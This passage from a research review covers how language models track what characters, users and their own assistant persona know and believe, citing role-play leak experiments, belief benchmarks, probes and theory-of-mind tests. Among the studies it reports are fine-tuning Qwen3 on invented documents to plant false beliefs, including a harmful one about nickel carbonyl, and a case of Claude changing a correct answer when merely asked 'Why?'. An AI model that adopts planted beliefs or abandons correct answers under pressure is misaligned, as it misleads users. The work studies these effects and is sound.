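Net use depended heavily on what the companion asked. It was 82 points when the companion asked what had been said, 53 when the question was only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when it was what to do next. Some of the leaks may have occurred because including the fact made the answer more useful to the companion, but models also revealed it when nobody had asked for it.

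A second set of scenes added actions the character could not see and private messages it could not read. Across 96 scenes with newly invented characters, net use averaged 61 points, ranging from 36 for foreign speech to 75 for unheard speech. The hidden facts also influenced what characters did. In four of the models, changing the hidden location made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to search the new place.

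These figures look much larger than the human effect, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Birch and Bloom's participants estimated what Vicki would do, whereas the models had to speak as the character. A fair comparison would need people to play the same characters with the same information as the models.

### Compliance that depends on the format

Larger commercial models did much better. Zhang tested six on the direct question about what had been said. Five rarely leaked: GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most about 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They used the fact in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't simply refusing to repeat it. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked foreign speech at 26 points when the scene listed the character's languages, but at only 3 with more reasoning.

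But some models kept the speaker ignorant only in certain formats. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B leaked speech the character hadn't heard in the first set of scenes but hardly at all in the second. To find out why, Zhang added features of the first set's prompts to the second set's. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. Changing only the description of the character raised Qwen's from 9 to 68. Neither change gave the character access to the speech.

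Two of the commercial models also leaked more when the general instructions and the companion's question were changed along with those two features. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1.

If a model wrote each line from a stable record of what the character knew, a change of layout shouldn't matter this much. Bortoletto and colleagues found a similar weakness inside models when irrelevant changes in wording made a probe less accurate at reading a character's beliefs. The results for GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 show that models can keep a character ignorant of hidden facts in both formats, but not whether they track the character's knowledge or follow a more general rule about hidden information.

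### An author who knows everything

Zhang suggests that the leaks come from the models' training data. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things that a character doesn't notice. A model given a full scene may therefore continue it as an author who knows everything in it. If so, telling the model to write the character's line as the scene's author should produce about as many leaks as asking it to play the character.

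Zhang tested this with the 11 open-weight models. The role-play figures are higher than the overall averages of 67 and 72 because every prompt asked what had been said. The last column gives the percentage of replies that used the fact when the character was allowed to know it.

| The model writes as | Net use, foreign speech | Net use, unheard speech | Use when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
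| The scene's author, writing the character's line | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator describing the scene | 95 | 97 | 98% |

A narrator is free to tell the reader about the mirror, so the narrator's figures don't measure leaks. They show that the models had the fact available. The character's and the author's figures are similar, as the explanation predicts.

On this reading, a model that leaks a fact may be correctly predicting the author, who usually knows everything in the scene, rather than failing to track the character. Writers also tend to mention a hidden object because it will matter later, so a model may be right to expect it to come up again soon.

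But a careful novelist who knows about the mirror would still not let a character who speaks no Spanish reveal it. Assuming an all-knowing author explains why the fact is available, but not why the wrong character says it. The leak would be a good prediction only if authors made this mistake fairly often or the prompt suggested a careless author. Zhang didn't measure how often real stories contain such errors.

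Some evidence suggests that models can pick up habits from text whose writer knew more than the speakers did. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, simulated conversations with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In one task, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The shared friend's name came up 13% of the way through on average when one model wrote the whole conversation with both lists in view, compared with 39% when separate models wrote the two speakers' lines and each saw only its own speaker's list.

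Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on conversations written with both characters' lists in view and had it speak for one character at a time. It sounded more natural but barely improved at finding the shared friend. Like the characters in the training conversations, it tended to name possible friends straight away, although it could no longer see the other character's list. A language model wrote those conversations, so they don't show how often human authors have their characters do this.

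The similar leak rates for characters and authors also have a simpler explanation. A model that answers the companion's question with whatever the prompt contains would leak equally in both cases, without representing an author. Training as an assistant could encourage this by rewarding informative answers. Testing base models on ordinary stories would help check this.

If a model is predicting an author, evidence about that author should change its output. A few pages in which characters never mention what they couldn't have heard should reduce the leaks, and pages by a careless writer should increase them. In four of Zhang's models, a few worked examples in the prompt lowered net use by 40 points. But examples also clarify the task, so they could reduce leaks regardless of what causes them.

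Zhang did not examine the models' activations, so it remains untested whether a model still represents the character's ignorance as it writes the leak. Researchers could train a probe to detect from the activations whether the character heard the speech, then apply it as the character begins to reply. If the probe worked and strengthening the signal it detected stopped the leak, the model would have tracked what the character knew without using it to choose the words. If the probe failed at that point but worked after a direct question, the model might work out what the character knows only when asked.

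### Listing, stating and removing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. In Zhang's role-play prompts, this instruction lowered net use by about 20 points, but it also lowered the use of permitted facts by 9 points. Longer reasoning rarely helped the open-weight models. Seven of them leaked foreign speech as often as before, and nearly all the improvement on unheard speech came from Qwen3.8-27B.

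Asking the model to list what the character can perceive before writing the reply worked better. This cut net use of hidden facts by 65% on average and lowered the use of permitted facts by only 2 points, but it depended on an accurate list. Four models left the hidden fact out of their lists and then almost never used it in their replies, but GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

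Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, take the opposite approach and have the model state what the character does *not* know. In one example, Liam leaves the front yard before Owen moves a radish from a crate to a bottle. The prompt instructs the model to work out what Liam does and doesn't know, then to think step by step about where he will look for the radish. The model writes that Liam doesn't know about the move and answers that he will look in the crate. The idea came from a pilot test in which Jeon and Lee added "Liam does not know that" or its equivalent to every event a character had missed. This substantially raised accuracy on false beliefs without lowering it on true ones.

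Jeon and Lee compared PICTURE with other prompting methods on three sets of false-belief questions. It beat the best alternative by 7.3 points on average across four older models, and also did better on three newer ones, including Qwen3-8B. One alternative, SimToM, has the model copy out only the events the character knows about and then answer from that shortened story. In 50 questions that Jeon and Lee checked by hand, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly removed events the character knew about in 30% of cases with SimToM, and made the equivalent error in 6% with PICTURE. It made the opposite error, treating events the character had missed as known, in 18% of cases with SimToM and 2% with PICTURE.

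PICTURE has been tested on questions with a correct answer, which are easier to control than free speech. Zhang's results suggest that it might work less well in role-play. A sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69. The scenes with invented characters marked each hidden event as inaccessible, but the characters still leaked information. In those scenes, the program supplied the statement of ignorance. PICTURE instead has the model write the statement just before answering, which may make the model more likely to use it.

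The most reliable remedy was to remove the hidden facts from the model's input. Zhang replaced each hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away," based on the program's record of what the character could access. Across the four kinds of hidden event, this cut the average net use of hidden facts from 60.7 points to zero and barely changed the use of permitted facts. The hidden facts also stopped influencing where characters searched.

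Jeon and Lee found that hiding events made answers worse, but in their experiments the model had to decide what to hide. When Zhang left that decision to the model, it too removed facts the character was allowed to know. Its use of permitted facts fell by 29 points for foreign speech and 41 for private messages.

Removing the fact also makes the task easier for people. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task when they don't have to overcome the curse of knowledge. For a model, removal solves the practical problem, but it doesn't show that the model can keep a speaker ignorant, because the model no longer has the fact to leave out. Training a model only on period text applies the same remedy to the training data. Removal also requires someone to know in advance what the speaker could access, and ordinary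 documents don't include a record of what their authors knew.

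## The user and the assistant as writers of a conversation

A chat transcript has two writers. The user is a real person whose beliefs the model can only infer from the messages. The model produces the assistant's words, which makes it harder to say whose beliefs they express.

### Asking a model what the user believes

One way to test whether a chat model registers a user's belief is to state the belief and then ask about it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. One group of questions has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". X is one of 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. The right answer is always "Yes", because the question is whether the user believes X, not whether X is true.

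Models did much worse when the belief was false. In the final version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. All 24 models in the study did worse on false beliefs.

The models had less trouble with other people's false beliefs than with the user's. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025) on the study, models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to somebody else ("Mary believes that..."), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models, the figures were 38.6% for the user's beliefs and 15.5% for other people's.

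Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) presents the findings as fundamental gaps in how models understand human perspective. The figures for Mary count against that reading, at least for the newer models, because a model that couldn't represent false beliefs should fail on Mary's too. The task also doesn't require an inference about the user. The sentence before the question contains the answer, so something must be stopping the models from repeating it.

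### Checking the claim instead of answering the question

Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that the models instead answer whether X is true. They tested ten open-weight models on KaBLE's 1,000 statements, using 18 expressions of belief, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?"

The gap in average accuracy between true and false statements depended on the expression. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on true statements for "vaguely remember", 49 points higher for "am certain" and 28 points higher for "believe", but about 14 points lower for "seriously doubt". That reversal makes sense if the models were judging whether the user was right. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so a model doing this would answer "Yes" more often when the claim is false.

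Models also seemed more likely to correct users who claimed to be certain. In the five largest models, accuracy never fell below 73% when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points on false statements and by less than 5 points on true ones.

The models' written reasoning supports the same explanation. A second model classified the reasoning in a sample of 9,000 responses, and 43% included a check of whether X was true. On false statements, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. In one example, the user supposed that the First Crusade aimed to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question was whether the statement was true, pointed out that the rulers were Muslim, and answered "No".

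The same features of a prompt could make a model both check facts and answer wrongly, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
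| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

An earlier version of the work, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (ICML 2026), tested nine models. In that version, the instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 51% to 88%.

One added sentence is unlikely to give a model an ability it lacked, so these gains suggest confusion about the task. Size doesn't explain the failures either. With the word "believe" and no extra instruction, Gemma 3 27B was right on 97% of false statements, while the larger Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was right on 33%. When the instruction ruled out fact-checking, the Qwen model reached 96%.

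But the right answer is always "Yes", so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise the score. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would help separate agreeableness from a real improvement, but Nguyen and Salim leave these for future work.

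They also examined the models' attention. In nine of the ten, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to the false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. When they reduced attention to the claim while the model was answering, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false, where the right answer is "No", fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not just become more inclined to agree. None of the other nine models clearly improved, so the causal evidence comes from only one model.

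### Reading the user from the model's activations

A model may represent what the user believes even when it answers a KaBLE question wrongly. Researchers can look for such a representation directly with probes, which they first used to read users' traits. Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation. Changing the activations along the corresponding directions changed the model's replies. Tak and colleagues later did something similar for emotions.

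Traits are only a rough guide to beliefs, since two people of the same age and education can disagree about whether honey goes bad. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) therefore looked for the belief itself. GPT-5-mini played users in 1,452 conversations about 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Each user believed the claim, disbelieved it or was unsure, and Kamdar tried to have them show this without saying "I believe". The conversation then moved to unrelated topics for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question.

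Kamdar ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and trained two kinds of probe, one for whether the claim was true and one for what the user believed. The table gives the probes' accuracy on claims they hadn't seen in training, and the accuracy of a baseline classifier that used only word frequencies.

| Point in the conversation | What the classifier predicts | Probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
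| User's first message | Truth of the claim | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| User's first message | User's belief | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| After the unrelated turns | Truth of the claim | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| After the unrelated turns | User's belief | 81.7% | 57.9% |

The user's choice of words in the first message mostly revealed the belief. The later result is more interesting because the probe predicted the belief well at the end of a question that didn't express it, where guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

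Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the part of the first message that revealed the user's belief, and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80%. The model therefore seems to hold the user's belief separately from the truth of the claim. It also seems to look up the belief when the topic returns, much like the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues found, which retrieve what a character knows. Kamdar notes that the model might still carry the belief forward in a form a linear probe can't read.

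The experiment did not show that this information affects the replies. Adding the direction for "the user believes this" to the activations had no reliable effect. The directions for different claims had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, so there may be no single direction for a user's belief. Activation patching produced garbled text, possibly because of a bug. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a probe can read a user's belief.

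Kamdar published the work as a blog post and describes it mainly as a way to get familiar with the inner workings of models. It covers one small, compressed model. GPT-5-mini simulated the users, and it may express beliefs more uniformly than people do. The figures for the truth of the claims are less certain than 1,452 conversations would suggest, because the test set contained only about 36 different claims.

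### The assistant as a character

The assistant is the other writer in the transcript. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it by building on Andreas's work and similar ideas from several others. A base model learns to simulate many kinds of speaker, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Training as an assistant then refines its picture of one character, and users mostly interact with that character. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the assistant believes, as one might ask about a character in a novel, but attributing beliefs to the model itself is more doubtful.

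The account predicts that fine-tuning a model to give reply y to message x will make it more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In a strict version, training examples work as evidence in Bayes' rule. They raise the probability of the kinds of speaker who would have written them, just as words in a web page can raise the probability that its author believes a hoax. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

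In one example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. The names are unrelated to the number of states, except that a person who uses them probably lived in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so.

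Researchers have also found a direction in chat models' activations that separates the assistant from other personas. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the assistant. This suggests that chat training selected a kind of speaker that the base model could already represent.

The assistant can also affect text in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it usually prefers, while its base model typically gave both outcomes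 about the same probability.

A model that distinguished the user from the assistant should give heads and tails equal probability here, since the user writes the next word. The result suggests that training as an assistant has changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how completely the assistant character explains a chat model's behaviour.

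### Mistakes the model has the information to avoid

On a rival view, training has merged the model with its persona, so there is no predictor behind the assistant, and the assistant's beliefs are the model's. Most conversations don't show which view is right, because a model predicting a knowledgeable assistant would give the same correct answers as a model that is one.

Mistakes are more informative when the model has the right answer but expects its persona to give the wrong one. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have made the same mistake. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model probably doesn't have the right count either. The reply about 38 states looks like an informative mistake, although the model gave it after training that may have changed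 the model in other ways.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an attempt to create these mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. In one version, the documents said Qwen3 wrongly thinks that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor (a helper molecule) for a particular enzyme. The documents described the mistake without showing Qwen3 making it.

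They then asked the model about Qwen3's belief and about the chemistry itself. They told the model that it was Qwen3 in two of the system prompts, to role-play Qwen3 in a third, and that it was Claude in a fourth. They also tested it without a system prompt. A model that predicts its persona should give the wrong answer about chemistry when writing as Qwen3 and the right answer when writing as Claude. If the model is simply its persona, the name in the prompt shouldn't matter.

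The model reported that Qwen3 holds the false belief under every prompt. It stated the false chemistry itself more often when the prompt named it Qwen3 than when it was named Claude or had no prompt, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. This pattern fits prediction of a persona, but the effect was moderate and didn't hold for every belief. The model hardly adopted a harmless false belief about haemoglobin, and it stated that the Great Wall is visible from space equally often whether it was named Claude or Qwen3.

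Harmful beliefs had a weaker effect. After training on documents saying that Qwen3 underestimates how easily the toxic gas nickel carbonyl forms, the model repeated that error less often than the harmless ones. If the model were only predicting what Qwen3 would say, the risk to the user shouldn't affect its answers. The researchers suggest that whatever produces the persona may have values of its own, like an actor who won't say certain lines. They acknowledge that the harmful beliefs may also have been less plausible.

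When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, the model again reported that Qwen3 held the belief, but the model never adopted the belief itself. They call this test clumsy because it is strange for a user to paste in many documents about Qwen3's odd beliefs and then ask about one of them.

The researchers also tested whether the model would keep to the limits of a persona's knowledge. They trained it on facts from 2025 and on the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model predicting Qwen3 should then decline to answer questions about those facts. The model declined 5% of the time under the short Qwen3 prompt, 6% under a long one, and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3, compared with 2% as Claude and 0% without a prompt. Before it learned the facts, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time. The model's own knowledge therefore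 affected its answers far more than the stated limit on Qwen3's knowledge did.

The researchers consider the result negative because they had thought much stronger adoption plausible. They conclude that the model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. The effect they did find may also have arisen because the model followed "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part, rather than predicting what Qwen3 would do by default. They propose training the identity into the model so that the test needs no system prompt.

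The weak effect doesn't rule out prediction either. The researchers point out that a model could be predicting an assistant who knows everything the model knows. Most examples of the assistant in its training would support that expectation, because developers reward correct answers. Even 20,000 documents about one mistaken belief might not outweigh those examples.

### Judging authorship in character

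A different kind of experiment tests whether a model keeps track of its default assistant persona while playing another character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries, again in character, and answered whether it had written them. The default assistant served as a 23rd judge.

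The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. On average, the personas claimed their own summaries with a probability of 0.78. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

To explain these judgements, G. measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Let H(e, x) be the average entropy of the model's predictions as it reads text x in the role of persona e. One might expect a judge e to compare itself with the real writer g:

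H(e, x) − H(g, x).

The larger this difference, the less e should be inclined to claim the text. When the assistant was the judge, the difference predicted the answers well (a correlation of −0.81). It failed for distinctive judges such as the pirate and the dragon. A comparison with the assistant worked better for them:

H(assistant, x) − H(e, x).

So the model playing a pirate tended to say it had written a text if reading the text as a pirate made it more certain of the next token than reading it as the assistant did, regardless of who had written it. G. tried each of 22 other personas as the baseline instead of the assistant. The assistant was among the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but one of the worst for judges similar to it.

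G. suggests that the model does a form of Bayesian inference with only two candidate writers, the current persona and the assistant. The model may not easily work out what a dragon would have written if the prompt doesn't set one up. This is speculation, as G. says, and the evidence is mostly correlational. Entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant correctly said it hadn't written famous texts that it found highly predictable.

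In another measurement, G. had a model write an answer as a noir detective and then read that answer under a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average loss was two to three times as high as under the detective prompt. The gap then narrowed over dozens of further tokens, which fits the idea that the model was revising its estimate of the speaker as it read.

These judgements concern voice, so they give little evidence about whether the pirate and the assistant hold different beliefs. They do suggest that the assistant is a strong default character, which the model still draws on when playing someone else, rather than one of many equally available personas.

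### One belief behind many answers

Andreas argued that beliefs belong to the individual authors a model simulates, and that a model trained on text by people who disagree need not have beliefs of its own. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They tested whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, could account for many different answers from the same model.

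Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.25. It should report a probability near 25%. It should recommend a test if told that the threshold for testing is 20%, but not if told that it is 33%. It should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, but refuse the bet if it wins only two. An observer who saw some of these answers could work out the model's degree of belief and predict the rest.

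Smolin and Wilder asked 16 such questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that the degree of belief z affects the probability of "yes" through

log[p(yes) / p(no)] = α + β · log[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are fitted separately for each question and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others.

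For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also responded differently to questions that should be equivalent, often requiring a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision described in other terms. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Using two underlying numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

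The stronger models therefore act as if each case comes with one belief that guides all their answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Andreas's view. He was writing about models that had learned from authors who contradict one another, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested chat models without asking them to play different people. The belief Smolin and Wilder inferred could belong to the assistant character. A better model might keep that character more consistent, which would explain why coherence rises with capability.

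Separating these possibilities would require asking the same 16 questions under different personas. If a cautious doctor and a faith healer each answered consistently, but their answers fitted different values of z, the beliefs would belong to the personas. If the value inferred from one persona's answers also predicted the other's answers, that would be evidence that the model as a whole holds the belief.

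To compare a model with its individual runs, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So even without a change of persona, part of the model's belief came from the text it had just written, much as Andreas had argued of base models.

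## What theory-of-mind tests show about how far the ability extends

Newer chat models acknowledged Mary's false beliefs far more often than the user's. In people, too, scores on false-belief tasks have only a limited relation to other measures of social understanding, as Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) point out in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. Success on one test therefore doesn't establish a general ability in either people or models.

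### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's models did very well on false-belief tasks. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone training them for it. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories used in such tasks, and GPT-3 failed the changed versions. *ToMBench* (2024), one of the larger tests that followed, compares models' suspected reliance on superficial cues to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

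Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have trained on them. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of change. Here is one of them beside the standard version:

| | Standard story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaving for school | Adu puts a flower in a chest. | Adu puts a flower on a chest. |
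| While Adu is away | Lin moves it into a suitcase. | Lin moves it onto a suitcase. |
| Where Adu should look on his return | In the chest | On the suitcase, where he can see it |

In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues asked how much of people's success on these tasks could come from the statistics of language. They gave the same short stories to people and to GPT-3. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and its predictions accounted for only part of the pattern in people's answers.

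### Altered stories and models that reason

de Haan and colleagues tested four models that reason before they answer: Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off, so they tested it both ways. All the models were almost perfect on the standard false-belief stories.

The researchers then asked two questions about each of seven altered stories, and gave full credit only if both the answer and the explanation were right. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without it. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two models scored 9 each. Two stories accounted for about four-fifths of the marks the reasoning models lost. One was the story of the flower on the chest, on which every model scored zero. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got any credit.

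In its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look where he had left it. Claude seems to have relied on the familiar plot. de Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the story is hard because one has to picture the room. The story is also a little unfair, because it says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and never says that he has looked around before the question comes.

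The researchers argue that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new ability. On this view, the failures Ullman found show that the ability was fragile, not absent. In another story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. But "Why?" can also suggest to a chat model that its answer was wrong, and Claude began its reply by agreeing that they were right to question its answer.

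The same paper includes another team's results on reworded moved-object stories. These results make the case for robustness look weaker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
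| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on questions about true ones, so its average score didn't change. It seems to have answered more often as if the character were mistaken, regardless of what the character had seen. A test with only false beliefs would have made this look like a large improvement. With more reasoning, the full version of o1 instead improved on true beliefs, from 37% to 49%.

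### How the ability develops during training

Chat models have had so much extra training that their scores are weak evidence of what text prediction alone produces. Rivière and colleagues studied base models, using checkpoints, copies that developers save at intervals during training. They compared three sizes of Olmo2, trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens, with four sizes of Pythia, trained on about 0.3 trillion.

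Researchers used 192 moved-object stories by Trott's team, including the matched versions in which the character sees the move. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model should favour the place where David expects the wine to be.

Size and training both mattered. Pythia stayed around chance even at 12 billion parameters, and so did the smallest Olmo2, with 1 billion parameters, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Olmo2 improved, late in training. By then they had been trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. If people learn about beliefs partly from language, they must learn from it much more efficiently than these models do, or have other help.

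The wording of the last sentence had a large effect. Averaged over all the checkpoints, the largest Olmo2 had these accuracies:

| Last sentence | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

These averages understate the finished model's ability because they include early checkpoints. At the end of the main stage of training, its accuracy in the lower left cell was slightly above chance. Further training as an assistant raised that accuracy markedly, but the word "thinks" still made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to David, even when he had seen everything.

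The researchers also checked whether the model could follow the story by asking where the object was at the start and at the end, who had first put it in place, and who had moved it. The largest Olmo2 learned to report the locations before it learned to answer questions about false beliefs, and it was more accurate on the locations. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events.

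Other answers fit that picture less well. The model could say that Marta had moved the wine, but it also favoured Marta when asked who had put it in the garage. That error alone needn't prevent it from tracking David's belief, which depends on what he saw, not on who stored the wine.

The model made a more serious error about Marta's own belief. She moved the wine, so she always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model wrongly favoured the garage. It favoured the garage even more strongly when David had missed the move, although what he knows doesn't affect what Marta knows. A model with a separate record for each character shouldn't make this mistake. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds.

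### Stories generated by a program

Altering a well-known story leaves most of its plot in place. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses a program called StorySim to build new plots. The researcher fixes a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random and tracks who is in which room. In a typical story, Bob sees Alice go to a second room, and she later moves to a third without his knowledge. The test question is where Bob thinks she is.

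GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered the standard Sally-Anne story correctly every time. On random stories that also had five events, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 87%. Both did much better than guessing, so they weren't only repeating a memorized answer to the Sally-Anne story, but they are less capable than their perfect scores on it suggest. Twelve students averaged 96% on generated stories.

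Getachew and Saparov then used stories with 100 events and asked about nested beliefs, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. For comparison, they asked a factual question with the same answer, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Every model did much worse on the belief question. In a 2026 revision that adds newer models, GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-4 by only 9 percentage points on the belief question.

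The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to track beliefs, because the factual question specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, a model has to work out that the last meeting of all three is the relevant event. Doing so is part of tracking beliefs, but it also requires searching through 100 events, where a model can easily miss the right one.

The errors support this reading to some extent. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story. Neither response attributes a wrong belief to anyone. When models named a wrong location, it was most often the room where the two characters had first met. That answer fails to account for Bob's later observation. o3-mini gave it especially often on nested beliefs, although it had been the best model on simpler ones.

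Changing the setting made less difference. GPT-4 did about as well on stories where characters jumped in and out of holes in a field, or joined and left conference calls, as on stories where they walked between rooms. So its method did not depend on rooms and containers, at least in stories with the same structure.

### Other languages and other tasks

If a model represents what someone believes, it should usually give the same answer when the story is translated. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated three existing tests into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and had people correct the translations. The tests use moved-object stories, conversations in which some participants miss a part, and negotiations.

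All the models tested on the conversations answered factual questions accurately in every language. Most did much worse on questions about beliefs, and their answers were less consistent from one language to another. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.8% of the belief questions correctly in English and 42.1% in Japanese. DeepSeek-R1 did much better but also varied, from 75.5% in English to 84.3% in Chinese. Larger models gave more consistent answers about facts but not necessarily about beliefs.

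Cultural references in the English originals may explain some of the variation. The comparison with factual questions rules out the simplest explanation, that the models couldn't read the translations.

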